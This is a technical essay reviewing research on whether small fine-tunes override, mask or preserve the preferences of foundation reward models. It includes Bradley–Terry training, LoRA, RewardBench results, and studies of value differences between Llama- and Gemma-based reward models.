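# How much small fine-tunes change the values of a foundation reward model

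## Reward models, small fine-tunes and what it means to change values

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every response in a training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score higher. Reward models can also be used without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

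Practitioners routinely download reward models from public hubs and use them off the shelf, as Puri and Prakash (2026) note in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. But a general model does not suit every job. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail, so the same two answers may deserve opposite rankings in the two settings. The usual remedy is a fine-tune, a further and much shorter round of training on examples from the new use. The model already has preferences from its earlier training, many of them about matters the new examples never cover, such as how it ranks a frank answer against a flattering one, or cautious medical advice against bold. The fine-tune may erase these preferences, hide them or leave them unchanged, and anyone who relies on the specialised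 model has reason to find out which.

A reward model's "values" here are its stable tendencies to score some kinds of value-laden response above others, and it "prefers" whichever of two responses it scores higher. Neither term implies that the network cares about anything.

### From language model to score

A large language model is a stack of layers that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its internal state. In an ordinary language model a last matrix converts the state at the final token into one number for every entry in the vocabulary, and from these come the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that matrix out and put a single vector in its place, the scalar head. If h is the final-layer state at the last token of response y to prompt x, and w is the scalar head, the score is

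r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Reward models use the last token's state because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt and response. In a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion weights, w is a list of 4,096 numbers. The remaining weights, roughly 7.5 billion, come from the language model.

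Geometrically, the dot product equals the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. A response therefore scores above zero when the angle between its internal state, h, and the scalar head, w, is less than 90 degrees, and below zero when it is more. A fine-tune can change the score by turning w or by moving h, but only moving h involves the body of the network.

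Training needs preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has labelled as the better. The link between labels and scores is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response a to response b at

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Suppose a reward model scores one summary at 3.1 and another at 1.1. The margin is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model in effect predicts that 88 people in a hundred would pick the first summary. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.13. If the label goes the other way, the loss is 2.13. Two summaries with equal scores give a probability of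 one half and a loss of 0.69.

The same formula determines how strongly each pair changes the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weighting factor as 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.12 for the agreeing label above and 0.88 for the contradicting one. Pairs that a reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. So, at least at the start, a fine-tuning set that contradicts the model's existing preferences changes them much more strongly than one that agrees with them.

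The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the training signal, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. A comparison of a reward model before and after a fine-tune therefore has to use margins between responses to the same prompt. If every score rises by 3, no preference has changed.

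Halving every margin makes the predicted probabilities less confident but leaves every ranking unchanged, so best-of-N sampling would return the same responses. Scale also has little effect on some reinforcement learning methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, subtracts the average score of a group of responses to one prompt and divides by the spread of those scores, which removes both the constant and the scale. A fine-tune that shrinks margins changes the model, but it reverses a preference only when a margin crosses zero.

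### Models that name the better response

A generative reward model keeps the language model's vocabulary output and has no scalar head. It receives an instruction, the prompt and both responses, and its next token, "A" or "B", indicates the better one. Scoring a single response this way requires a second one for comparison. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write this reference response, presents the pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first, and averages the two probabilities that the response being scored is better, which gives a score between 0 and 1. *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model to write out its reasons before the verdict. The training started from about 40,500 examples with written reasons and used these to produce reasons for a million labelled pairs that had none.

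The two designs are closer than they look. When only "A" and "B" are in play, the probability of "A" is σ(Z(a) − Z(b)), where the Zs are the raw numbers that the network assigns to the two tokens, so the ordinary training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with Zs in place of scores. The GRAM researchers add label smoothing, which treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. They show that the loss then becomes

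−log σ(Z(a) − Z(b)) + ε (Z(a) − Z(b))

The second term penalizes large margins. With their setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises beyond it, so training no longer pushes the model to become ever more confident.

Scalar and generative reward models generalise differently. Trained from the same Llama model on the same preference data, the scalar version reached 69.3% accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and the generative version 66.8%. On pairs from other sources, the generative version did better, with 80.0% against 74.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because mapping a response straight to a number gives a strong signal that a well-trained language model can fit too closely. If they are right, results about fine-tuning scalar reward models may not apply unchanged to generative ones.

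### Foundation reward models and cheap adaptation

A foundation reward model is one that developers train broadly enough for use on many tasks with little or no further training. GRAM, for example, starts from an instruction-tuned Llama model with three or eight billion weights and is trained in two stages. In the first stage, the model is trained on 400,000 prompts, each with two responses and no indication of which is better, and learns to write both responses. This is meant to teach it how responses relate to prompts, and how two answers to one prompt can differ, without the expense of preference labels. In the second stage, the resulting model learns from preference labels to output "A" or "B" to identify the better response.

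The user then adapts the model to their own task. Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, judging summaries and judging harmlessness, with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 or 10,000 labelled pairs. With 3,000 summarisation pairs, about a thirtieth of the full set of 92,000, the model reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on the full set.

To find out where that performance comes from, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they kept the fine-tune constant at 5,000 labelled summarisation pairs and varied the training before it.

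| Earlier training on unlabelled response pairs | Accuracy on summarisation |
|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs, all summaries | 74.7% |
| 100,000 general pairs, some of them summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries filtered out | 67.4% |
| None | 56.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the first stage, the 5,000 pairs raised accuracy only six and a half points above chance. Even unrelated pretraining added another eleven. Most of the skill of a specialised reward model of this sort therefore comes from what it learned before the fine-tune. But the experiment tested only how well the model compares responses, not which kind of response it favours, so this reliance on earlier training doesn't show that the model's earlier leanings survived the fine-tune.

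It also applies only to summarisation. The adaptation tests evaluate each specialised model on its own task, the summary judge on summaries and the harmlessness judge on harmlessness. They don't measure whether the summary judge, after training on its 3,000 pairs, still ranked a safe reply above a dangerous one as it had before. That is a reasonable way to test if the aim is to cut labelling costs, but it doesn't show what happened to the model's other preferences.

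In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar foundation reward models on labelled data from the start. They used 15 million preference pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, labelled by readers' votes, to train models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They then fine-tuned on human preference sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Starting from the forum-trained model improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, and the gains were largest where preference data was scarce. In a preliminary comparison, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole site (83.3 against 84.4 on RewardBench, for example). This suggests that preferences learned in one domain carry over to others. That training was far larger than a small fine-tune, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that training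 on one domain changes a model's preferences only in that domain.

### What the standard benchmarks count

The obvious way to check a specialised reward model is to run it again on a general benchmark. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used one. Each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug in the other's code. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat with deceptive wrong answers, safety and reasoning, and the benchmark also includes some older preference test sets. A reward model's result is the percentage of items on which it scores the better response higher, so guessing would give 50%.

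*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new and come from real users, and in most domains the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Five of the six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus, which means staying on the question. The sixth, ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1%, of the top models that Malik and colleagues list. According to Puri and Prakash, its makers trained it on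 26 million curated preference pairs.

These tests measure competence. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy over agreement with human preferences because preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. That is sensible in a benchmark, but it excludes much of the material that would reveal a model's values. A fine-tune could, for example, reverse how a reward model ranks deference against independence without changing its RewardBench 2 score. Conversely, a fall in the mathematics score may reflect lost skill and no change in values. Outside the ties domain, the score also depends only on which response ranks first, so a margin that shrinks from 30 to 1 still counts as a win.

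### How small a fine-tune can be

The GRAM experiments used a few thousand pairs, which is towards the upper end of what "small" covers here. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs in a single pass, in batches of sixteen, for a total of 63 weight updates. Fine-tunes at the lower end come from personalisation, which aims to fit a reward model to one person. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a form of per-user fine-tuning that takes three optimisation steps on four pairs from the user's history. They reset the weights and repeated the fine-tuning for every new judgment, even when the user was the same.

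They ran it mainly as a yardstick for speed. Their own method does without the usual backward pass through the network and was six to ten times faster. For each pair in the user's history it adds a small correction to one matrix W in selected layers:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are internal states at the last token of the chosen and the rejected response, v is a direction derived from the scalar head, and η sets the step size. For a simplified network of one layer they prove that reversing all the user's labels exactly reverses the resulting change in any margin. The arithmetic behind the proof is instructive. The new margin is the old margin plus a correction that depends on the user's pairs. The earlier preference stays in the sum, and the new data wins only where the correction is the larger of the two. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many layers over many steps, and nothing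 guarantees that its effects separate so neatly.

Most small fine-tunes also limit how many numbers they train. The common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer uses

W′ = W + s · BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training would adjust 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 262,000 (1.6% as many). Puri and Prakash used rank 32 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of their reward models. For the one built on Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to about 84 million trainable numbers, around 1% of the model. They trained the scalar head in full, outside the adapter.

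A fine-tune that trains only one per cent of the parameters can still have a large effect on the score. The score depends on the final internal state only through its component along w. Suppose a LoRA change has rank one, the smallest possible, so that B is a single column b, which points along w, and A is a single row a. Near the top of the network, and leaving normalisation aside, this shifts the score by an amount proportional to a · z, where z is the input to the layer. The row a picks out some feature of the response, and the fine-tune can raise or lower that feature's weight in the score without limit. Low rank restricts how many separate things a fine-tune can change in each matrix, but does little to limit how far it can change any one of them.

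Some methods adapt a reward model without changing its weights. Yu and colleagues trained a generative reward model to follow a written principle that the user supplies with each request, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. On 50 principles not used in training, it ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the language model it started from. Examples can replace principles, though they seem to work less well. Wang and colleagues put a user's past choices into the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels to describe a person with the opposite taste. The reward models still gave the same ranking in about 86% of the cases they had first ranked correctly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that when a simplified one-layer transformer is given only choices, its predictions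 for some new users stay wrong however many examples the prompt contains. Adding how long the person took to decide solves this problem, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

All of these prompt-based methods preserve the earlier values in the sense that deleting the principle or the examples restores the original scores exactly.

### Where the earlier preferences come from

A reward model gets its tendencies both from the language model it is built on, which was pretrained on a large amount of text and usually instruction-tuned, and from the large-scale preference training that turned that language model into a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of language model affects what a reward model can do, even among versions within one family. Reward models built on Llama and on Google's open Gemma models differ in some of their values after training on the same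 preference data. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GRAM that had gone through only the first stage of training and had never seen a preference label. Once a cue in the prompt made it answer "A" or "B", it ranked pairs of responses about as well as the full model, so a good part of its judgment was there before it was trained on people's preferences.

The distinction affects how one reads a fine-tuning result, because "the earlier preference" could be the language model's or the one the reward model had after preference training. Suppose that after a small fine-tune a reward model begins to favour flattering answers, although neither the new pairs nor the preference training encouraged flattery. The fine-tune may have created the tendency as a side effect, or it may have weakened the effect of preference training and exposed an older tendency of the language model. To tell which,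 one has to measure the language model's own preference. The language model has no scalar head, but one can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two responses, token by token and adjusted for length, as Puri and Prakash do.

### Overridden, masked or persisting

Suppose a foundation reward model scores frank feedback above flattery by an average margin of 4, over a few hundred pairs on essays, business plans and recipes. A company then fine-tunes it on 2,000 pairs of legal summaries. How much, if at all, does this change the model's preference for frankness?

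A preference for frankness persists through a fine-tune if the reward model still scores frank responses higher. This can be tested by scoring the same few hundred pairs again after the fine-tune. The pairs must come from outside the fine-tune's domain, because within it the new data may have taught the model the answer directly. Persistence is a matter of degree. Average margins of 3.5 and 0.3 both favor the frank response, but at 0.3 the preference is nearly gone. An average can also hide differences between topics, such as a reversal on recipes and a solid lead on essays.

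The preference is masked if it has vanished from the scores but the network still stores it and it can return. To show this, one has to bring it back by means that could not have taught it. One way is to train the model further on something irrelevant, such as pairs about the correct formatting of dates, and check whether the preference for frankness reappears. Another is to make a small change to the network, such as removing a single direction from its internal states. Either test needs a control, a similar model that never preferred frankness and that goes through the same treatment. If the control also starts to favour frank answers, the treatment created the preference rather than recovering it. Similarly, language models can lose a skill after fine-tuning while keeping the stored knowledge, which researchers call spurious forgetting.

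One could train a simple classifier on the model's internal states to separate frank responses from flattering ones. If it succeeded, that would show that the model still represents the difference, but not that it has a masked preference, since a model can represent the difference without favouring either kind of response.

An overridden preference no longer shows in the model's behaviour across domains, and neither unrelated training nor small interventions bring it back. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence consists of failed attempts to recover the preference. Each failure makes it more likely that nothing is left to recover, but the next method might succeed. A report of an overridden preference should therefore list the attempts that failed, and it should also rule out general damage to the model. If the fine-tuned model can no longer tell a good answer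 from a bad one in any domain, it has lost its preference for frankness along with its other preferences, and it would be odd to call that a change of values.

Recovering a reward model's original preferences by removing a LoRA adapter doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still held them. LoRA freezes the original weights W and adds an update BA, so subtracting BA from W + BA leaves W whatever BA did. Once the old scalar head is also restored, if the fine-tune changed it, every earlier preference returns, even if the adapter had reversed them all. By this test, no LoRA fine-tune could ever override anything. Full fine-tuning is just as reversible if someone keeps a copy of the original model, and nobody would take that copy as evidence that the new model still holds the old values.

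Developers can also merge the adapter into the model by computing W′ once and discarding the two thin matrices. The merged model gives the same scores, up to rounding, but has no adapter to switch off. Whether a preference is masked or overridden cannot depend on which version a company ships. Switching the adapter off is still useful as an exact baseline, because it lets researchers compare the same network on the same text with and without the fine-tune, as Puri and Prakash do. But evidence that a preference survives has to come from tests of the fine-tuned weights themselves, and those tests should work equally well on the merged model without access to the original.

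## Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma from the same preference data

A reward model inherits tendencies from the language model it is built on. If these tendencies still show in its scores after preference training on tens of thousands of pairs, they may well also survive a later fine-tune on two thousand pairs about something else. Researchers can measure what survives preference training by training different language models on the same preference data and comparing the resulting reward models.

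### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Testing a reward model normally means choosing some responses for it to score, which limits what the test can find. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using only single-token responses, which are few enough to test them all. They gave the model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as a response, and sorted the tokens by score. A Gemma model has about 256,000 tokens and a Llama 3 model about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. This exhaustive token search needs a separate pass through the network for every token, but it finds the actual highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses.

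The search covered ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The sharpest contrast was between two small models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" also near the top. The one built on Llama ranked three spellings of "freedom" highest, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

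That pair is an extreme case, though. Some spelling of "love" ranked first for all four Gemma models, but it also ranked first for four of the six Llama models and second for a fifth. Any difference between the two families is therefore one of degree.

The researchers measured how closely each pair of models agreed in ranking the tokens, then tested which facts about the models predicted that agreement. A shared base model on its own explained 27% of the variance. When the regression also included how close the two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient for a shared base model fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient for leaderboard closeness was 0.69. These ten models can't reliably separate the effects of base model, size and rank, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion weights and ranked in the leaderboard's top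 five, while all the Llama models were smaller and ranked tenth or lower.

### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with a more specific hypothesis and better controls. They borrowed two word lists from psychology. Agency words concern a person's own goals and abilities, such as "freedom", "success" and "skills". Communion words concern relationships with others, such as "love", "friends" and "family". Psychologists have used the two categories since the 1960s and have checked the lists against experiments and people's descriptions of themselves. The published lists contain stems such as "achiev*". The researchers completed these by hand because automatic completion of "win*" also produced "winter" and "wing".

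They also replaced the single question with 54. The 27 positive prompts combine an adjective ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), a scope ("ever", "in the world" or "of all time") and one of three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The other 27 ask for the worst thing instead. A reward model might score "friends" highly after any question, perhaps because the word is common, so the negative prompts are an important check. If the score reflects a preference for friendship, "friends" should score high as the greatest thing and low as the worst.

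The ten public models passed this check. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on negative prompts. The effect size, which is the difference between the families divided by the spread within them, was between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists call medium. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher curve is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

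The top of the list matters most in practice, because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both push towards the highest-scoring responses.

| Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their highest-scoring words, so "Llama prefers agency" is true only relative to Gemma. Christian and colleagues expect this difference to carry over to chatbots trained with these reward models, which is plausible, but they did not train any to test this.

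A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts, as a difference in values should. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. That looks more like a bias towards certain words than a value, so the evidence for inherited values rests mainly on agency, communion and care.

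The public models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could produce a gap between the families. To address this, the researchers looked for the same difference in the language models themselves and trained new reward models under identical conditions.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

The researchers gave the same 54 prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns found in both vocabularies, using next-token probabilities instead of reward scores. Llama again ranked agency words higher for positive prompts, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative prompts. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training, and at least part of it existed before instruction tuning.

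Christian and colleagues' 2025 study had already found another trace of pretraining. Most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Common words also tend to be pleasant, and controlling for this weakened the effect on the positive prompts, but on "the worst thing ever" it still held for eight models. How often a word occurs has little to do with how good an answer it is, but pretraining teaches a model to predict which words are likely.

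The 2026 study then turned the difference between two language models into a reward function. The argument starts from the usual form of RLHF, which rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₁ be the starting model, r the reward, and β a constant that sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. The language model that strikes the best balance is

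π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out of any reward margin, leaving the log ratio of the two probabilities. The algebra holds even if π₂ was not made by fine-tuning π₁. As long as both models give every response a nonzero probability, substituting Gemma for π₁ and Llama for π₂ gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward is implicit because nobody trained a model on it.

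Used directly, the log ratio gives silly results. Suppose Gemma gives some scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 13.8. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the logarithm is only 1.6. The scrap of code would top the list, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the weighted score is

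½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the scrap of code about 0.000007. The weighted score is no longer the reward in the derivation, but it shows which differences between the models would be visible in their answers, which is arguably more useful for comparing values. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, so the same list read from the bottom describes the change from Llama to Gemma.

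To test the weighted score on a known change, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma on 360 examples that answered a "greatest thing" question with one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The trained copy then answered each of nine held-out prompts with one of the ten words. When the researchers compared it with the original, the weighted score ranked those ten words highest, and authority was the only moral theme that showed any change.

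The researchers then compared the real models on the original prompt, over the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Freedom" ranked first in the direction from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 models, from one to seventy billion weights, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap also tended to grow with model size. With Llama 3.2 3B held fixed, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 against the smallest Gemma to 1.29 against the largest, so the largest Gemma must give the word less probability. The difference is therefore probably not specific to small models, at least for this prompt.

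It is less clear how a preference of this kind gets into the reward model, and Christian and colleagues do not settle the question. A reward model replaces the language model's vocabulary output with a scalar head that normally starts from random numbers, so it has no meaningful preferences until training begins. Presumably the internal states already group words in ways that reflect pretraining, and the head picks up those groupings as it learns to separate chosen from rejected responses.

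### How much preference data closes the gap

For the controlled experiment, the researchers turned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B into reward models with identical settings. They used LoRA at rank 32, the Bradley–Terry loss, batches of sixteen pairs and two passes through the data. They trained one Llama and one Gemma model on Skywork, a curated collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. They trained others on samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 weight updates and ran exhaustive token search on it.

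In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models on agency and communion was widest at the first saved copy. It narrowed over the next few copies as both models moved towards the middle, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, with the models still clearly apart. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". By 4,000 of the 9,578 updates, two random tokens from the vocabulary were already in their final order about 88% of the time for Llama and 93% for Gemma.

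The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models closed only with around 100,000 preference pairs. The collection the pairs came from made little difference.

| Reward models compared | Preference training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Open |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 pairs, Skywork | Open, but narrower than early in training |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Largely closed |
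| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | 632,000 pairs from a mixture, plus Skywork | Wide open |

The figure of 100,000 is uncertain because each point comes from a single trained model per language model and amount of data, so some of the variation could be chance. Every run also made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs had more weight updates, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that continuing to train doesn't help much once the ranking has settled, and that any benefit of a larger dataset comes from new pairs, but this is a guess from one run.

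Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, is a clear exception to the figure. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its distance from the Llama model did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. At 106,000 pairs, it still differed from both other models. The amount of data needed to remove an inherited tendency evidently depends on the tendency and the language model, and may be well above 100,000 pairs.

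The last row of the table covers reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues published in 2024. Ordinary preference training can damage the language model's ability to write text, because the loss does not depend on that ability. Yang and colleagues kept the old vocabulary output alongside the scalar head and added a penalty for losing the ability, hoping the reward model would generalise better to new kinds of text. Models trained this way on 632,000 pairs, and also trained in the ordinary way on Skywork, showed one of the most striking gaps in the study. Three of the ten public models come from this series, including the pair that differed on love and freedom.

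An obvious explanation is that a penalty for losing the ability to generate text also preserves any values tied to that ability. Christian and colleagues think this is possible but say it needs a targeted experiment. These models also differ from the controlled ones in data and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. If the explanation is right, developers face a tradeoff, because a method that makes a reward model more reliable on unfamiliar text would also make its inherited leanings harder to remove.

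### Other effects of the starting model

Language models show a similar pattern when they go through preference training themselves. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the choice between honesty and kindness. In their test stories, someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks for an opinion. The language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would really give it, and picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices the researchers estimated the weights in a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people:

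U = ω(inf) · U(inf) + ω(soc) · U(soc) + ω(pre) · U(pre)

The three terms are how accurately the remark conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω set how much each term counts. A separate number, φ, describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

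The researchers started from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters, and trained each on two preference collections with two methods. One method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In most of the eight combinations, the weights the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of training and then levelled off. As expected, UltraFeedback, a collection that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, pushed both models towards accuracy, and Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness pushed them towards kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on accuracy than Llama throughout training, with every collection and method.

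The one exception was PPO, under which φ ended up at about 0.7 for both language models and both collections, so the starting model no longer made a difference on this measure. Under DPO it still did, and φ for Qwen ended up close to 1. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may be why their results converged. ArmoRM is based on Llama and is one of the ten public reward models that Christian and colleagues examined.

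Together, the two studies also make it less clear what the word lists measure. Qwen-based reward models favour words about closeness to others more than the Gemma and Llama ones do, while the Qwen language model gives blunter feedback than the Llama one. The models differ in size and type, so these findings don't contradict each other. But a reward model that gives "love" a high score as the greatest thing in the world does not necessarily prefer the kinder of two replies about a bad cake, and an audit that relied on word rankings alone could easily misjudge which reply it prefers.

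The starting model's influence on tests of competence varies by subject. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from different language models and data and ran them on RewardBench 2. In mathematics, the language model mattered most. A reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.6%, while one built on a Llama ten times the size scored 69.9%. On the test of whether answers stay on the question, the data could matter much more. Reward models built on the same language model scored 71.3% after training on one preference collection and 93.7% after training on another. If values behave like skills in this respect, a modest amount of data will change some inherited tendencies but hardly affect others.

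The version within a family also mattered. Reward models built on different instruction-tuned versions of the same pretrained Llama ended up between 68.2% and 72.8% after training on the same preference data. When Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a language model from Tulu, an openly documented series built on Llama, reward models built on Tulu worked well. Reward models built on Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same pretrained Llama often failed to improve the language model, even when they had better benchmark scores. In best-of-N sampling, however, benchmark scores predicted performance well for all kinds of reward model. Replacing a reward model's base may therefore change how well it works in training as well as what it favours.

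### From large preference training to a small fine-tune

Inherited tendencies should largely survive a small fine-tune. The difference between Llama and Gemma was still clear after training on 77,000 general preference pairs, so 2,000 pairs of legal summaries should change it very little. I am cautious about this inference because the general pairs were not chosen to teach anything about agency or communion, and the controlled experiment never varied that condition.

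This makes the inference reasonable for a fine-tune on a subject unrelated to the value in question, but weak for any fine-tune whose preference pairs relate to that value.

Training the copy of Gemma that learned to praise obedience on 360 examples, repeated fifty times, was enough to replace "Love" as its answer to the greatest-thing question, although the whole Gemma family shares that preference. This was an easy test, because the copy was a language model rather than a reward model and the training dictated the answer. But Puri and Prakash also needed only 1,000 pairs to reverse preferences of a leading reward model. The value gap, meaning how far the preferred and rejected responses differ in the values they express, seems to be what matters, and the number of pairs doesn't measure it.

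The controlled runs also include no measurements at the scale of a small fine-tune. The first saved copy comes after 1,000 updates, or 16,000 preference pairs, whereas Puri and Prakash's entire fine-tune took 63 updates. The gap was widest at that first copy, but nobody recorded what happened before it, and both studies of training over time suggest that early updates change the model most.

A finished reward model also has a scalar head that is already trained, so pairs that agree with its existing preferences should change it less than they would change a new reward model. The closest thing to a test of this is the series of models by Yang and colleagues. The model names end in "ft", which suggests that the ordinary training on Skywork was a fine-tune of an existing reward model. If so, the gap between Llama and Gemma was still visible after a second round of training on tens of thousands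 of pairs, but we can't tell how much that round changed the gap without measurements from before it.

The argument also overlooks the difference between preferences that a reward model inherits from pretraining and those it learns from preference training. Agency and communion tendencies go back to pretraining on enormous amounts of text, while a preference for refusing dangerous requests may come largely from preference training, which uses far less data. The durability of inherited preferences is therefore not evidence that learned ones are durable, and the learned ones are often what a company most wants to keep.

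The measurements also have narrower limits. All the controlled runs used LoRA, so they don't show whether full training would remove the tendencies sooner. They cover three language models of two or three billion weights and rely on one-word answers, whereas real reward models score paragraphs. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar themes, but Christian and colleagues describe running that search on a Gemma-based model, so it can't show whether Gemma and Llama also differ on longer answers.

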